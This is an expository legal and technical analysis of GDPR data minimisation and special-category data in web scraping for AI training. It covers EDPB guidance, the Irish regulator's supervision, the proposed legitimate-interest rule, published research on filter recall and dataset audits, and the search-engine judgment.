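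The scraping guidelines phrase the second part slightly differently, as whether there is an *equally effective* and less intrusive way. The words "equally effective" matter a great deal in machine learning, where removing data often reduces performance slightly, so a developer can say that almost any narrower scrape would be less effective. The EDPB nevertheless considers that narrowing the criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial" to meeting the condition, and adds that pseudonymised or synthetic data may be another less intrusive way.

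The two necessity tests overlap heavily, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice held that the condition in Article 6 must be examined together with minimisation. Failing them can have different consequences, though. If a developer breaches minimisation by collecting telephone numbers it had no use for, the obvious remedy is to delete the numbers. If the whole scrape fails the necessity step, the developer has no legal basis for any of it, including the pages it trained on.

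When the balance of interests goes against a controller, it can add mitigating measures to reduce the effect on people, but the EDPB warns in its opinion against confusing these with measures the GDPR already requires, such as not collecting unnecessary data. The guidelines make this distinction less clear, because their executive summary mentions excluding certain sources and categories both as a way to comply with minimisation and as a possible mitigating measure. A cautious developer would treat exclusions as compulsory where it doesn't need the data, and as mitigation only where it gives up data that would have been useful.

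### What the Irish authority has asked of companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees more AI products than most authorities because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In this voluntary process, which is separate from formal inquiries, companies discuss products with the DPC before they start processing data. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the number of AI products and services involved at about 180.

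The Data Protection Commission (DPC) gives minimisation its own chapter, and its summary page, *DPC AI Insights Report*, lists it among the areas where supervision secured significant improvements. Most of the engagements ended with recommendations. This is the DPC's assessment of its own work, and it names legitimate interest and transparency as the main areas of focus, so it is only modest evidence about how well developers minimise data.

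According to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the DPC required Meta and LinkedIn to adopt data minimisation measures before using EU users' data to train generative AI. The DPC has not approved either company's processing or found it compliant. It also opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models, which examines lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency.

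The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been firmer about some sources. On 4 December, its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reported that several companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents extract from users' private messages. The DPC told them that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and obtained commitments that they would not do it. People who wrote to those users would probably not have known that an agent was reading their messages. Because the DPC acted while this was still a plan, it did not have to consider how well the companies would have filtered the messages.

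### Does discarding most of the pool prove excess?

The developer in the example stored 700,000 pages and trained on 150,000, or about 21% of them. An authority could take this as evidence that the other 550,000 were unnecessary. The developer itself judged them unnecessary when it rejected them, and it has the burden of showing compliance. An authority can also check the percentage from the developer's records more easily than it can judge the quality of an assessment made a year earlier.

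The developer can answer that necessity depends on what it could reasonably have known before scraping. It can add that judging developers by the percentage of pages they use favours those that filter less. If it had used all 700,000 pages, its usage rate would have been 100%, but it would have trained a model on another 550,000 pages of personal data.

The second argument is the better one, so the percentage alone should not decide the matter. The reasons for rejecting the pages are much more informative. Suppose they divide as follows, again with made-up figures:

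| Reason for rejection | Pages | What the developer could have known before fetching |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of another page | 250,000 | Rarely anything |
| Poor text | 200,000 | Little on a first scrape, more after a trial |
| Wrong language or subject | 100,000 | Often enough to exclude the site |

Pages in languages the model will not support are the hardest to justify collecting, because a developer can set criteria for language and subject in advance. A developer that fetched 100,000 such pages has probably collected too much. Duplicates are easier to justify fetching, but the developer has little reason to store a page after recognising it as a copy.

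What data minimisation requires for poor-quality text depends largely on whether the developer ran a trial. For example, the developer might have first fetched 8,000 pages, 1% of the total, and found a group of sites where only 2% of pages were good enough to train on. If those sites account for 300,000 of the stored pages, excluding them would remove 6,000 training pages and 294,000 pages that would otherwise be discarded. The developer would then store 400,000 pages and train on 144,000.

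The developer may object that this is not equally effective, because it loses 4% of its training data. But the remaining sites yield 36 usable pages for every 100 stored, so if the developer can find more sites of the same quality, it could replace the missing 6,000 usable pages by storing about 17,000 extra pages, far fewer than 300,000. The objection would be stronger if the poor sites contained something the others lacked, such as the only large collection of text in a regional language. The requirement that data be adequate would then support collecting pages from those sites.

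So a developer that ran such a trial, narrowed its criteria and recorded why could defend a usage rate of 21% or even lower, while a developer that collected everything because storage was cheap would struggle to defend a rate of 60%.

### The proposed rule on legitimate interest for AI

EU legislators may soon change the law surrounding this test. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 also contained a new Article 88c for the GDPR, which would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. This would have been subject to safeguards, including data minimisation when choosing sources and when training and testing.

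Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the idea behind the article in a joint opinion in February 2026, provided safeguards were in place. The Council of the EU asked national delegations for their views on the article. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the first attempt at a common position. The rule was still in the draft when EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warned that it could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

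On 15 April a second compromise removed the article. Agence Europe described this as an explicit stance against the article that went further than the two data protection bodies had. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticised the shift of most of the Commission's remaining reforms into recitals and EDPB guidance. The rule returned as Article 88bis after Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency. In response to a leaked draft, ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject the rule in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). Governments kept it in the negotiating mandate they agreed on 21 October.

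Supporters say the rule would bring certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but their right to do so has been legally contested. Cornelißen (2026) thinks in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new article would write the existing practice into law. The Commission presented the wider package as urgent for Europe's competitiveness. The Irish minister Helen McEntee promised simpler rules that would still maintain "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Some businesses wanted more, and the Swedish employers' federation had called the Council's earlier retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

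The harshest criticism comes from noyb, the campaign group led by Max Schrems. Its *AI* (2026) calls the mandate "digital expropriation". noyb reads Article 88bis as an automatic assumption that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for data they entered decades ago. The Council added references to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on implementing legal duties, but noyb points out that both apply anyway. It also expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

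Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the effect more cautiously. In Rudl's reading, Article 6 remains the legal basis and the right to object still applies, although Rudl calls that basis shaky. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, whereas noyb names Germany among the position's supporters. Germany's reported objections include the lack of an impact assessment and details of the cookie rules, so its vote does not show that it opposed Article 88bis.

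If Article 6(1)(f) remains the legal basis, its conditions should remain too, and noyb's claim that the balance would be automatic goes further than the reference to that article suggests. Minimisation is more secure because it comes from Article 5, which applies whatever the legal basis, so a new rule about the legal basis would not remove it. Even if the final text drops the Commission's clause on minimisation, *Schrems v Meta* would bar a company from using all the data it holds without limits on time or type.

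The more realistic risk is indirect. Once the GDPR names AI development as an accepted reason for processing, developers may treat "developing AI" as a sufficient purpose, and nearly all data is necessary for a purpose that broad. Authorities could still insist on a specific purpose under Article 5(1)(b), but companies could cite the new article in their defence.

The European Parliament expects to take its position in February 2027. The wording could still change after that, and the article has already been removed from the text once.

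## Ways of collecting less, and what filters miss

To show that it needed all its data, a developer must know how well the model would have worked with less. Researchers have developed ways to calculate this, and engineers use various filters to reduce the data. Both have limits that affect the legal argument, because the calculation usually requires the full dataset and every filter lets some personal data through.

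### Measuring what a model needs

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat minimisation as an optimisation problem. They start from a table with one row for each person and one column for each attribute, such as age or income. For each cell, the developer either keeps the value or removes it. The goal is to keep as few cells as possible without making the model noticeably worse:

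minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ′) − J(θ) ≤ α

B is a grid, the same size as the table, that marks which cells to keep, and ‖B‖₁ is the number of cells kept. J is the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are on average. θ is the model trained on the full table, and θ′ is the model trained on the reduced one. The tolerance α is the largest increase in loss the developer will accept. Both losses are measured on the original, complete table, so the reduced model must still work for people whose data the developer removed.

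Finding an exact solution is infeasible even for small tables. A table of 100 people and 10 attributes has 1,000 cells, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections of cells to keep, and testing each one requires training another model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore fix the number of cells in advance, use approximate methods to search for a good selection of that size, and look for a number that stays within the tolerance.

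The GDPR does not set a value for the tolerance α. If α is zero, a developer can claim to need every cell that improves the model even slightly, while a large α would let it discard most of the table. Choosing α is therefore a legal judgement, and it reopens the dispute over whether a narrower scrape has to be "equally effective". The formula also gives every cell the same weight, so a postcode counts as much as a diagnosis.

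Counting cells is a poor way to judge who benefits from a reduction in data. Suppose a bank has ten attributes for each of 1,000 customers and decides to keep 2,000 of the 10,000 cells. It could drop the records of 800 customers and keep all ten attributes for the other 200, or it could keep two attributes for all 1,000. Both options remove 80% of the data, but only dropping records takes anyone out of the table completely. With web text, dropping a record means removing a page, and dropping an attribute means masking a name or telephone number on a page that stays.

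Ganesh and colleagues tested their approach on telemarketing data from 11,162 bank customers and on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. With the bank data, keeping only 18.75% of the table's cells reduced accuracy by 2%, and keeping only 6.25% reduced it by 5%. The datasets are small and the models simple, so these percentages do not apply to text models, but the method does not depend on the size of the data.

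They also ran one of their search methods five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the cells each time. No two selections overlapped by more than 25.51%. Two random quarters of the same table would share about a quarter of their cells, so the method hardly favoured any particular values. There may therefore be no single set of necessary data. That would make it hard for a developer to argue that it needed a particular person's record, and equally hard for an authority to say which records the developer should have left out.

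### Smaller datasets can still identify people

Lawmakers expect minimisation to protect people if someone steals the data, so Ganesh and colleagues attacked their own minimised datasets. In a re-identification attack, an attacker who already has information about someone tries to find that person's row. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to fill in the removed cells. Ganesh and colleagues did this with statistics from a separate, public half of the data.

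Re-identification remained easy. For the handwritten digits, the risk score stayed close to its maximum of 1 for most methods, even when only about 20% of the data was left. The test assumed that the attacker had the original records to compare against, though most thieves would have less. Reconstruction also remained a significant risk at the smallest sizes, because attributes correlate and an attacker can often guess one from the others. The digits were easier to protect against reconstruction than the bank data, but had a higher re-identification risk.

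Dropping whole records at random reduced both risks roughly in line with the size of the dataset, because nobody can find a person in a table that no longer includes them. Dropping the least useful attributes did little against re-identification on either dataset, because the remaining attributes could still single people out. A developer that keeps every page and masks some details may therefore not protect people in proportion to the amount of text it removes.

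Ganesh and colleagues then changed the selection to also penalise attributes with many distinct values, which identify people best. With a moderate penalty, the re-identification risk fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to surveillance video in *Only What's Necessary*. They keep fewer frames, or blur and mask parts of each frame, and score each setting on how well one model still detects unusual events and how well another can still infer private attributes such as gender or skin tone. A developer can rule out any setting that another beats on both scores.

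Both approaches affect people unequally. Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to remove data that resembles the majority, because that data is the most redundant, and this leaves minorities more exposed in the data that remains.

### Most methods start from the full dataset

The formula compares the reduced model with a model trained on all the data, so a developer has to collect all of it to find out what it did not need. Ganesh and colleagues accept this, and read "collection" in data protection law as selecting data from a large set that somebody has already gathered, such as a census. That reading suits a company that buys access to a government database, but it does not help a scraper, which is already processing personal data when it fetches a page.

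Staab and colleagues survey 13 families of techniques that reduce data in the machine-learning pipeline, and sort them partly by whether the reduction happens before or after the data leaves the person it concerns. Six of the families work only on data the collector already has.

| Where the data shrinks | Example | Who still receives the full data |
|---|---|---|
| On the person's own device | Federated learning, in which devices train locally and send only model updates | Nobody directly, though a collector can sometimes extract examples from the updates |
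| Before a request for more data | Active learning, in which the developer asks only for examples the model needs | The collector, but only for the examples it asks for |
| Between collection and training | Removing duplicates and poor text, or generating synthetic data from real records | The collector |
| During training | Central differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the model | The collector and whoever trains the model |

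The techniques that protect people earliest mostly need their devices to take part. A scraper has no contact with the people whose data it copies, so it cannot use their devices to add noise or train locally. Active learning is the closest to something a scraper could do. A developer could scrape a small batch, train on it, see which kinds of text the model lacks and scrape only those. Staab and colleagues count this as protection for anyone whose data the developer never requests.

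Techniques can also conflict. Staab and colleagues note that differential privacy requires more data to reach a given accuracy, so a developer who uses it to protect people from leaks through the model might collect data about more people.

They conclude that data selection, which includes quality filtering and deduplication, currently requires the developer to collect every example first, including those later discarded. Selection protects people against theft of the stored data only if the developer replaces the original database with the selected data.

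A trial scrape, like the one in the earlier example, partly solves the problem because the developer can run the calculation on the sample before fetching the rest. The developer still needs filters to choose between individual pages.

### What each filter reads and removes

| Filter | What it reads | What it removes | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address exclusion | The web address | Whole sites or sections, before the crawler fetches them | Misses copies on other sites and drops harmless pages on listed ones |
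| Pattern matching | The characters in a text | Strings with a fixed format, such as card numbers | Misses names and unfamiliar formats, and flags other long numbers |
| Trained detector | Words and their context | Names, addresses and other identifiers | Misses details with little context or in languages it saw rarely, and flags public names |
| Quality scoring | The text as a whole | Pages that score below a threshold | Keeps well-written pages however private they are |
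| Deduplication | A page compared with the others | All copies except one | Misses altered copies and always leaves one |

A filter's *recall* is the share of real cases it finds, so a telephone-number filter with 90% recall misses one number in ten. Its *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are real cases. Developers can usually raise one by lowering the other.

### Addresses and patterns

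Address exclusion is the only filter in the table that can prevent collection, but it depends on private material staying where the developer expects it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a public dataset of images and captions from the web. They traced a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but the copy in the dataset came from an image-hosting site. A developer that had excluded the social network would still have collected the document, and deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

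Filtering by site category is also unreliable. Hong and colleagues looked for children's data on sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for kids. They mostly found toys and cartoons, and 34% of the samples came from a forum about radio-controlled models. Children's birth certificates and passports turned up in news articles and on blogs. A developer that blocked only children's sites would miss these documents, but would lose a great deal of ordinary text by blocking all news sites and blogs.

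Pattern matching uses rules for the shape of a string, such as an "@" between a username and a domain. It works very well on data with a fixed format. *Hardening x402* (2026), which tested filters on the text that accompanies payments by AI agents, reports perfect precision and near-perfect recall for email addresses, international bank account numbers, card numbers and social security numbers. The same rules found none of the names, because no pattern can list every human name.

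Ordinary web data is messier. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, 2026) improved the best existing patterns for detecting personal information and ran them on the Pile, a training dataset of 383 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). They checked 1,750 detections by hand to estimate how many were genuine overall.

| Type | Detections in the Pile | Estimated genuine | Share genuine |
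|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |

Almost four in five of the apparent phone numbers were something else, partly because software code contains many ten-digit numbers, including a common constant that begins with the Dallas area code. Deleting every match would damage a lot of harmless text, and deleting every page that contains a match would lose far more.

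Subramani and colleagues measured only precision. To measure recall, somebody would have to read whole documents and mark every phone number, which would be a huge task and would expose the data to the readers. It is therefore unknown how many phone numbers these patterns miss. The patterns also cover only North American formats, so a developer that used them without changes would leave most European phone numbers in place.

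Some identifiers survive several rounds of cleaning. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) found many identifier-like strings in Dolma, a training dataset whose curators had used pattern matching, filters for personal information and several stages of deduplication. Not all of these strings are personal data, so the finding is evidence that filtering is difficult, but it doesn't measure how many people are affected.

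### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark names, addresses and other identifiers. It uses the surrounding words, so it can tell a person called Paris from the city. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free detector that runs on a laptop, is a useful example because its developers and an outside researcher have published detailed results for it.

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report a recall of 98% on a large synthetic benchmark. On synthetic medical and legal questions, which resemble the more sensitive parts of the web, it was 79.5%. Further training on a tenth of that second dataset raised recall to 96%, so a developer that adapts the tool to its own data can do much better than one that installs it and moves on.

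The filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, and 32% when there was no clue. It found only 41% of postal addresses even with a clue in front. In tests with a clue before the identifier, it found 96% of identifiers in English and 72% in Turkish. De Bourcy and colleagues state that the tool is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

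*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the filter of that name on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. Recall was between 70% and 85% on most of the personal-information data, but 49% on English financial documents. The filter did worst on names and addresses and best on email addresses. It found almost nothing in general name-recognition texts in Ukrainian and Persian.

That last result probably overstates the problem for developers collecting text in Bulgarian, an EU language that also uses the Cyrillic alphabet. The texts were encyclopedic, and the filter is meant to find private individuals, so it should leave many of the people in an encyclopedia unflagged. De Bourcy and colleagues measured 89% recall on synthetic Russian text. Recall on real web pages may lie between these figures, and a developer can find out only by testing the filter on its own pages.

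Published error rates also depend on what the testers count as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, built a small detector for 12 types of identifier and set it to raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. On one benchmark, whose labels they had revised, it found 98% of card numbers, 90% of phone numbers and 91% of driving licence numbers. Under the benchmark's original labels, the same output included only 31% of the driving licence numbers.

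Hsu and Berlin removed the original labels for numbers in sentences that gave no hint of what the number was, reasoning that even a person could not tell a passport number from an order number without context. This is a fair way to test a detector. Under the GDPR, however, a passport number identifies its holder whether or not the word "passport" appears next to it, so the worse result on the original labels may be closer to what a developer needs to know.

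Commercial products vary just as much. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 documents, tested four detectors on 1,773 documents that the auditors had annotated. Presidio, an open-source tool that combines patterns with a trained name detector, found 97% of the documents containing social security numbers. Google's product found 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The auditors recorded eleven types of sensitive information, including seven that none of the tools could detect. They ended up annotating the documents by hand.

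Processing time used to be a good reason for relying on patterns alone. Subramani and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that model-based tools were too slow for datasets as large as the Pile. In October, Hsu and Berlin measured about 60 texts per second on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a billion texts would take about 194 days, or roughly a day on 200 processors. Web pages can be longer than the conversations they timed, and so may take longer to process, but a large developer would now find it hard to argue that using model-based tools is infeasible.

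Saved output from a detector carries the same risk as a log of rejected pages. Privacy Filter can produce a report listing each name and address it found, with its position in the text, which amounts to an index of the personal data the developer meant to remove.

### Quality scores and duplicates

Quality filters score pages by how useful the text is for training and take no account of privacy. In many pipelines, including the one in the running example, they remove far more pages than privacy filters do. This reduces the number of people in the training set, and developers may be tempted to count it as minimisation. However, a careful, grammatical account of someone's cancer treatment is likely to score well, while a garbled list of shop opening hours is likely to fail. Recall for personal data is not a meaningful measure of a quality filter, because the filter is not designed to detect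 such data.

Deduplication compares pages, usually by computing a short fingerprint of each, and keeps one copy of any that match. It has a clear privacy benefit when the same leaked document appears hundreds of times. It cannot remove anyone whose data appears only once, and it leaves one copy of everything else. Small changes, such as a cropped image or a new page header, produce a different fingerprint, so the software can miss a duplicate unless it allows for near matches. The pattern of removals can also leak information about the pages involved.

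Developers often run these filters after storing the pages, because they need to compare a page with many others to find duplicates and may want to adjust a quality threshold later. But fingerprints are enough to find exact copies, so a developer could keep the fingerprints and delete repeated pages as they arrive.

### Personal documents in a filtered dataset

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a filtered pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs released in 2023. Its curators built it as a candidate pool for experiments on choosing training data. They took the material from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. The published dataset consists of captions and links to the images, which users download themselves.

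The curators discarded images and text that their toxicity filters flagged. They also ran a face detector, and the download software blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off. In their tests, the detector had about 91% recall and 76% precision, so they knew it would miss some faces. They published the position of each detected face so that the software could blur it, but anyone can also use those positions to extract the faces.

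In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million image-caption pairs). About 21% of the image links failed, roughly a fifth of them because the site refused access, but the captions were still in the dataset. They used software to read the text inside the images, then searched that text and the captions with Presidio and keyword lists. Presidio often mistook random strings for identity numbers, so they checked the flagged images by hand before counting any.

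They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. They also found résumés, which they studied in most detail:

1. A keyword search returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 images still downloaded.
2. They removed illegible images and obvious fakes, leaving 805 résumés.
3. They searched online for each person and kept only those whose profile or news coverage matched the résumé on at least three points, such as job title and university. This left 168.

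Some of the résumés gave details of disability, race, religion or criminal record. Some named other people, including referees and children, so a person could be in the dataset because someone else had applied for a job.

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 résumés correspond to about 168,000 in the whole. The count would vary between random samples, with a standard error of about 13, the square root of 168. Hong and colleagues widened the usual margin because they were making several estimates at once. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and they report the lower end.

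The real number is probably higher, because the keywords were in English, some people have no public profile to match, and some images had disappeared by 2025. A random sample of this size is strong evidence for things that occur hundreds of times, like résumés, but much weaker evidence for rare finds. The few children's passports that turned up are not enough to reliably estimate how many are in the dataset.

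Hong and colleagues tested the face blurring separately by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' program had found none. They looked at all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854, while the others were drawings or false alarms. That is 0.854% of the sample, or about 109 million images in the full dataset, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces were tiny and would be hard to recognise, but others were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

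Blurring also does not remove the data that cameras add to many image files, and the download software extracts this data. In a random set of 5,000 files with location fields, 28.6% gave precise coordinates. A filter for one type of personal data does not remove the others, so a developer needs to know which types its pool contains before choosing filters.

### What 95% recall leaves behind

A filter with 95% recall would be better than many of those above. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation described 95% recall as acceptable for patient names and social security numbers. The paper concludes that some leakage will always remain.

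In an example with made-up figures, a developer collects a billion pages, of which 20 million contain a private phone number and 100,000 contain a named person's medical details. The developer has a filter for each type of information, and each filter finds 95% of the pages containing that type and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Phone numbers | Medical details |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that contain them | 20,000,000 | 100,000 |
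| Pages the filter finds | 19,000,000 | 95,000 |
| Pages the filter misses | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Other pages wrongly flagged | 980,000 | 999,900 |
| Share of flagged pages that are genuine | 95% | 9% |

The filter misses a million pages with phone numbers, more than the entire scrape in the earlier example. The medical filter misses far fewer, but about ten of every eleven pages it flags are false alarms, because medical details are rare and even a small error rate adds up across almost a billion other pages. A developer might make the filter less sensitive, which would reduce false alarms but let more medical histories through.

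A filter is more likely to miss some of a person's data when that data appears more than once. If a page contains five identifiers and the filter finds each with 95% probability, independently of the others, it finds all five only 77% of the time. On the same assumptions, if someone's phone number appears on 20 pages, the chance that the filter catches every one is 36%. Adding a second filter with independent errors would reduce the million missed pages to 50,000, but the actual reduction would be smaller because filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same things, such as unusual names.

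The GDPR does not set a minimum recall, and no filter could reach 100%. But under the accountability principle, a developer should be able to say what its filters miss and how it knows, which requires testing them on a sample of its own pages. The score in a tool's documentation would not be enough, because Privacy Filter's results vary so much from one kind of text to another.

Where a filter runs can matter more than how accurate it is. For example, a developer might download 20 million pages that contain phone numbers. If the developer filters out the numbers in memory, as the EDPB recommends for data with a recognisable format, a filter with 95% recall leaves one million pages with phone numbers on disk. If the developer instead writes everything to the raw store and later applies a filter with 99% recall to the training copy, only 200,000 pages with phone numbers reach the model, but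 all 20 million remain in the store.

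## Sensitive data collected by accident

If a filter misses one phone number in twenty, the developer has to justify the remaining numbers under data minimisation. Missing medical histories at the same rate may breach Article 9, which bans processing special category data unless an exception applies.

Under the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and legitimate interest, a developer can argue that it needed the data, or that its interest in building a model outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Article 9, which bans processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, has no general balancing test, and legitimate interest is not one of its exceptions. Article 88bis, the Council's proposed rule on legitimate interest for AI, would therefore not lift the ban by itself.

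### Why the exceptions rarely fit scraped pages

Several of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) concern particular settings, such as employment, medical care and legal claims, and those for research and substantial public interest depend on a separate EU or national law. Explicit consent is as impractical for a scraper as ordinary consent. The exception most likely to help covers information that people have manifestly made public.

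The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public covers only what people reveal about themselves. A blogger who writes about her own depression may have made it public, but she cannot do the same for her brother's. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice asked whether the person had explicitly chosen to make the information available to the general public. Crawling a page does not establish who wrote it or what audience they intended. The EDPB adds that posting something on an open website is not consent to scraping, even if the site has no robots.txt file.

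Sensitive data covers more than the list in Article 9 suggests. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner can indirectly disclose sexual orientation. By that reasoning, Article 9's ban could cover an ordinary wedding notice, which a filter for health or religious data would miss.

A developer often learns what a page contains only after fetching it, so a breach can happen before anyone could have prevented it. The EDPB considers it likely that developers will process some special category data despite their precautions. It also states that scraping such data is unlawful if nothing in EU data protection law justifies it. Breaches of Article 9 fall in the same top tier of fines as breaches of the Article 5 principles.

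### Reading health data in order to remove it

A filter must read health data to find it. Reading is processing whatever its purpose, so a developer that runs a health detector over its pages processes health data on every page the detector correctly flags. The detector also produces a new label recording that a page about a particular person concerns an illness. Article 9 has no exception for finding data in order to delete it.

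EU legislators have treated reading sensitive data for a similar protective purpose as needing permission. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, allows some processing of special category data to detect and correct bias. EU governments' negotiating position on a separate package of amendments to the Act restored the condition that such processing be strictly necessary, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. If reading sensitive data for a good purpose fell outside Article 9 of the GDPR, the legislators would not have needed to permit it. The comparison is imperfect, because bias testing analyses the data over a longer period, whereas a deletion filter reads each page once.

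The EDPB tells developers to filter out special category data, so it evidently does not consider filtering unlawful, but it does not name an exception that covers it. A sensible explanation is that the developer has already processed the health data by fetching the page. The filter adds one short operation and, if it works, ends the rest of the processing. If the law penalised filtering, a developer that never checked its pages would be better off than one that did.

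That explanation does not cover the labels, which can remain after the pages are gone if the developer saves them. Excluding sites by address avoids this problem because the developer never reads the pages.

### The search engine judgment

The EDPB bases its approach on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), which the Court of Justice decided in September 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links from search results for their names. The linked pages included a satirical montage about a politician and reports of a criminal conviction. France's data protection authority declined to order the removals, and the French Council of State asked the Court of Justice how the ban on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine.

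The Court refused to exempt search engines from the ban on processing sensitive data. An exemption would have left people without protection against the results for their own names, and the Court called the processing and dissemination of such data a particularly serious interference with people's rights. But it held that the ban applies to the operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A strict ban would have made search engines unlawful, because no operator can check every page on the web for sensitive data before indexing it.

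The operator did not write the page, so the Court based the operator's responsibility on linking the page to a search for someone's name. The ban applies once the person concerned makes a request and the operator checks it. The operator must then normally remove the link, unless an exception applies or the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

### The EDPB's conditions for scraping

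In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB argues that this reasoning can also cover the "incidental and residual" collection of special category data for AI training. The term covers processing that a controller does not intend but cannot fully avoid, even with preventive measures in place. A developer must show that it meets four conditions:

- its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
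- it processes special category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose;
- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and how far, the scrape includes such data, and therefore to prevent its collection;
- the developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of the data.

If the developer meets them, Article 9 still applies, but only within the developer's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB lists the minimum measures for each stage of development. These measures differ greatly in how they affect a page that the developer never trains on.

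| Stage | What the developer should do | Effect on a discarded page |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out special category data and exclude sites that structurally contain it | Can prevent the developer from fetching the page |
| After collection | Delete the data immediately or as soon as anyone identifies it, and on a plausible request from the person | Applies in full |
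| During development | Prevent extraction from the model, test it against privacy attacks and filter its outputs | Little, because the developer did not train the model on the page |
| In use | Monitor outputs, block sensitive ones and consider methods that make a model unlearn data | Little, for the same reason |

Half of these safeguards therefore concern what a model might reveal. For discarded pages, protection depends almost entirely on not collecting them or on deleting them afterwards. The duty to delete covers "datasets" in general, so a developer that marks a medical page as unsuitable for training but leaves it in the raw store has not met the condition.

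Some of the conditions are in tension. A developer must say both that it is hard to tell which pages contain sensitive data and that it uses effective tools to find those pages. As the tools improve, the claim of difficulty becomes weaker. The EDPB expects developers to follow technical progress, check regularly whether their measures work and replace those that do not. A developer could therefore meet the conditions with one scrape and fail them by repeating it in the same way two years later.

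### Where the comparison with search engines is weak

Search engines and AI developers both use crawlers that copy public pages in bulk without knowing what is on them. Neither writes the pages, and both would have to stop crawling if the law required them to read everything in advance. This similarity is the strongest reason for extending the judgment to AI developers.

The Court based its solution partly on the difficulty of checking pages, but it also relied on a person finding a link under their own name and asking the operator to remove it. People rarely know that a developer has copied a page about them, and they cannot see the copy in a raw store. The EDPB keeps a role for requests, but it has to add duties to filter and delete data without one, which the Court did not impose on Google.

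A search engine can remove a link in moments, whereas the EDPB notes that nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. This difficulty may limit what a developer can do about data in the model, but not about the stored raw data, where the developer has full control of the files and can delete a page as easily as Google removes a link. If responsibility follows capability, a developer's responsibility is greatest for the data it never used.

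The public interest is also weaker for a raw store than for a search engine. A search engine helps people find information, and the Court weighed that against the rights of the person named. Nobody outside the company can read a raw store, so keeping a stranger's medical post there does nothing for freedom of information. The developer can reply that storage is less intrusive because it does not show the post to everyone who searches for the author's name. That is a good reason to treat the interference as less serious, but Article 9 does not exempt minor interferences.

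The analogy therefore works better for collection, when neither kind of company can know what it will find, than for long-term storage. The EDPB partly accepts this, since it limits the ruling to activities similar to those in the judgment and requires a separate analysis for each case. It does not specify which similarities count, and a court could disagree with it.

### Sensitive data that users volunteer

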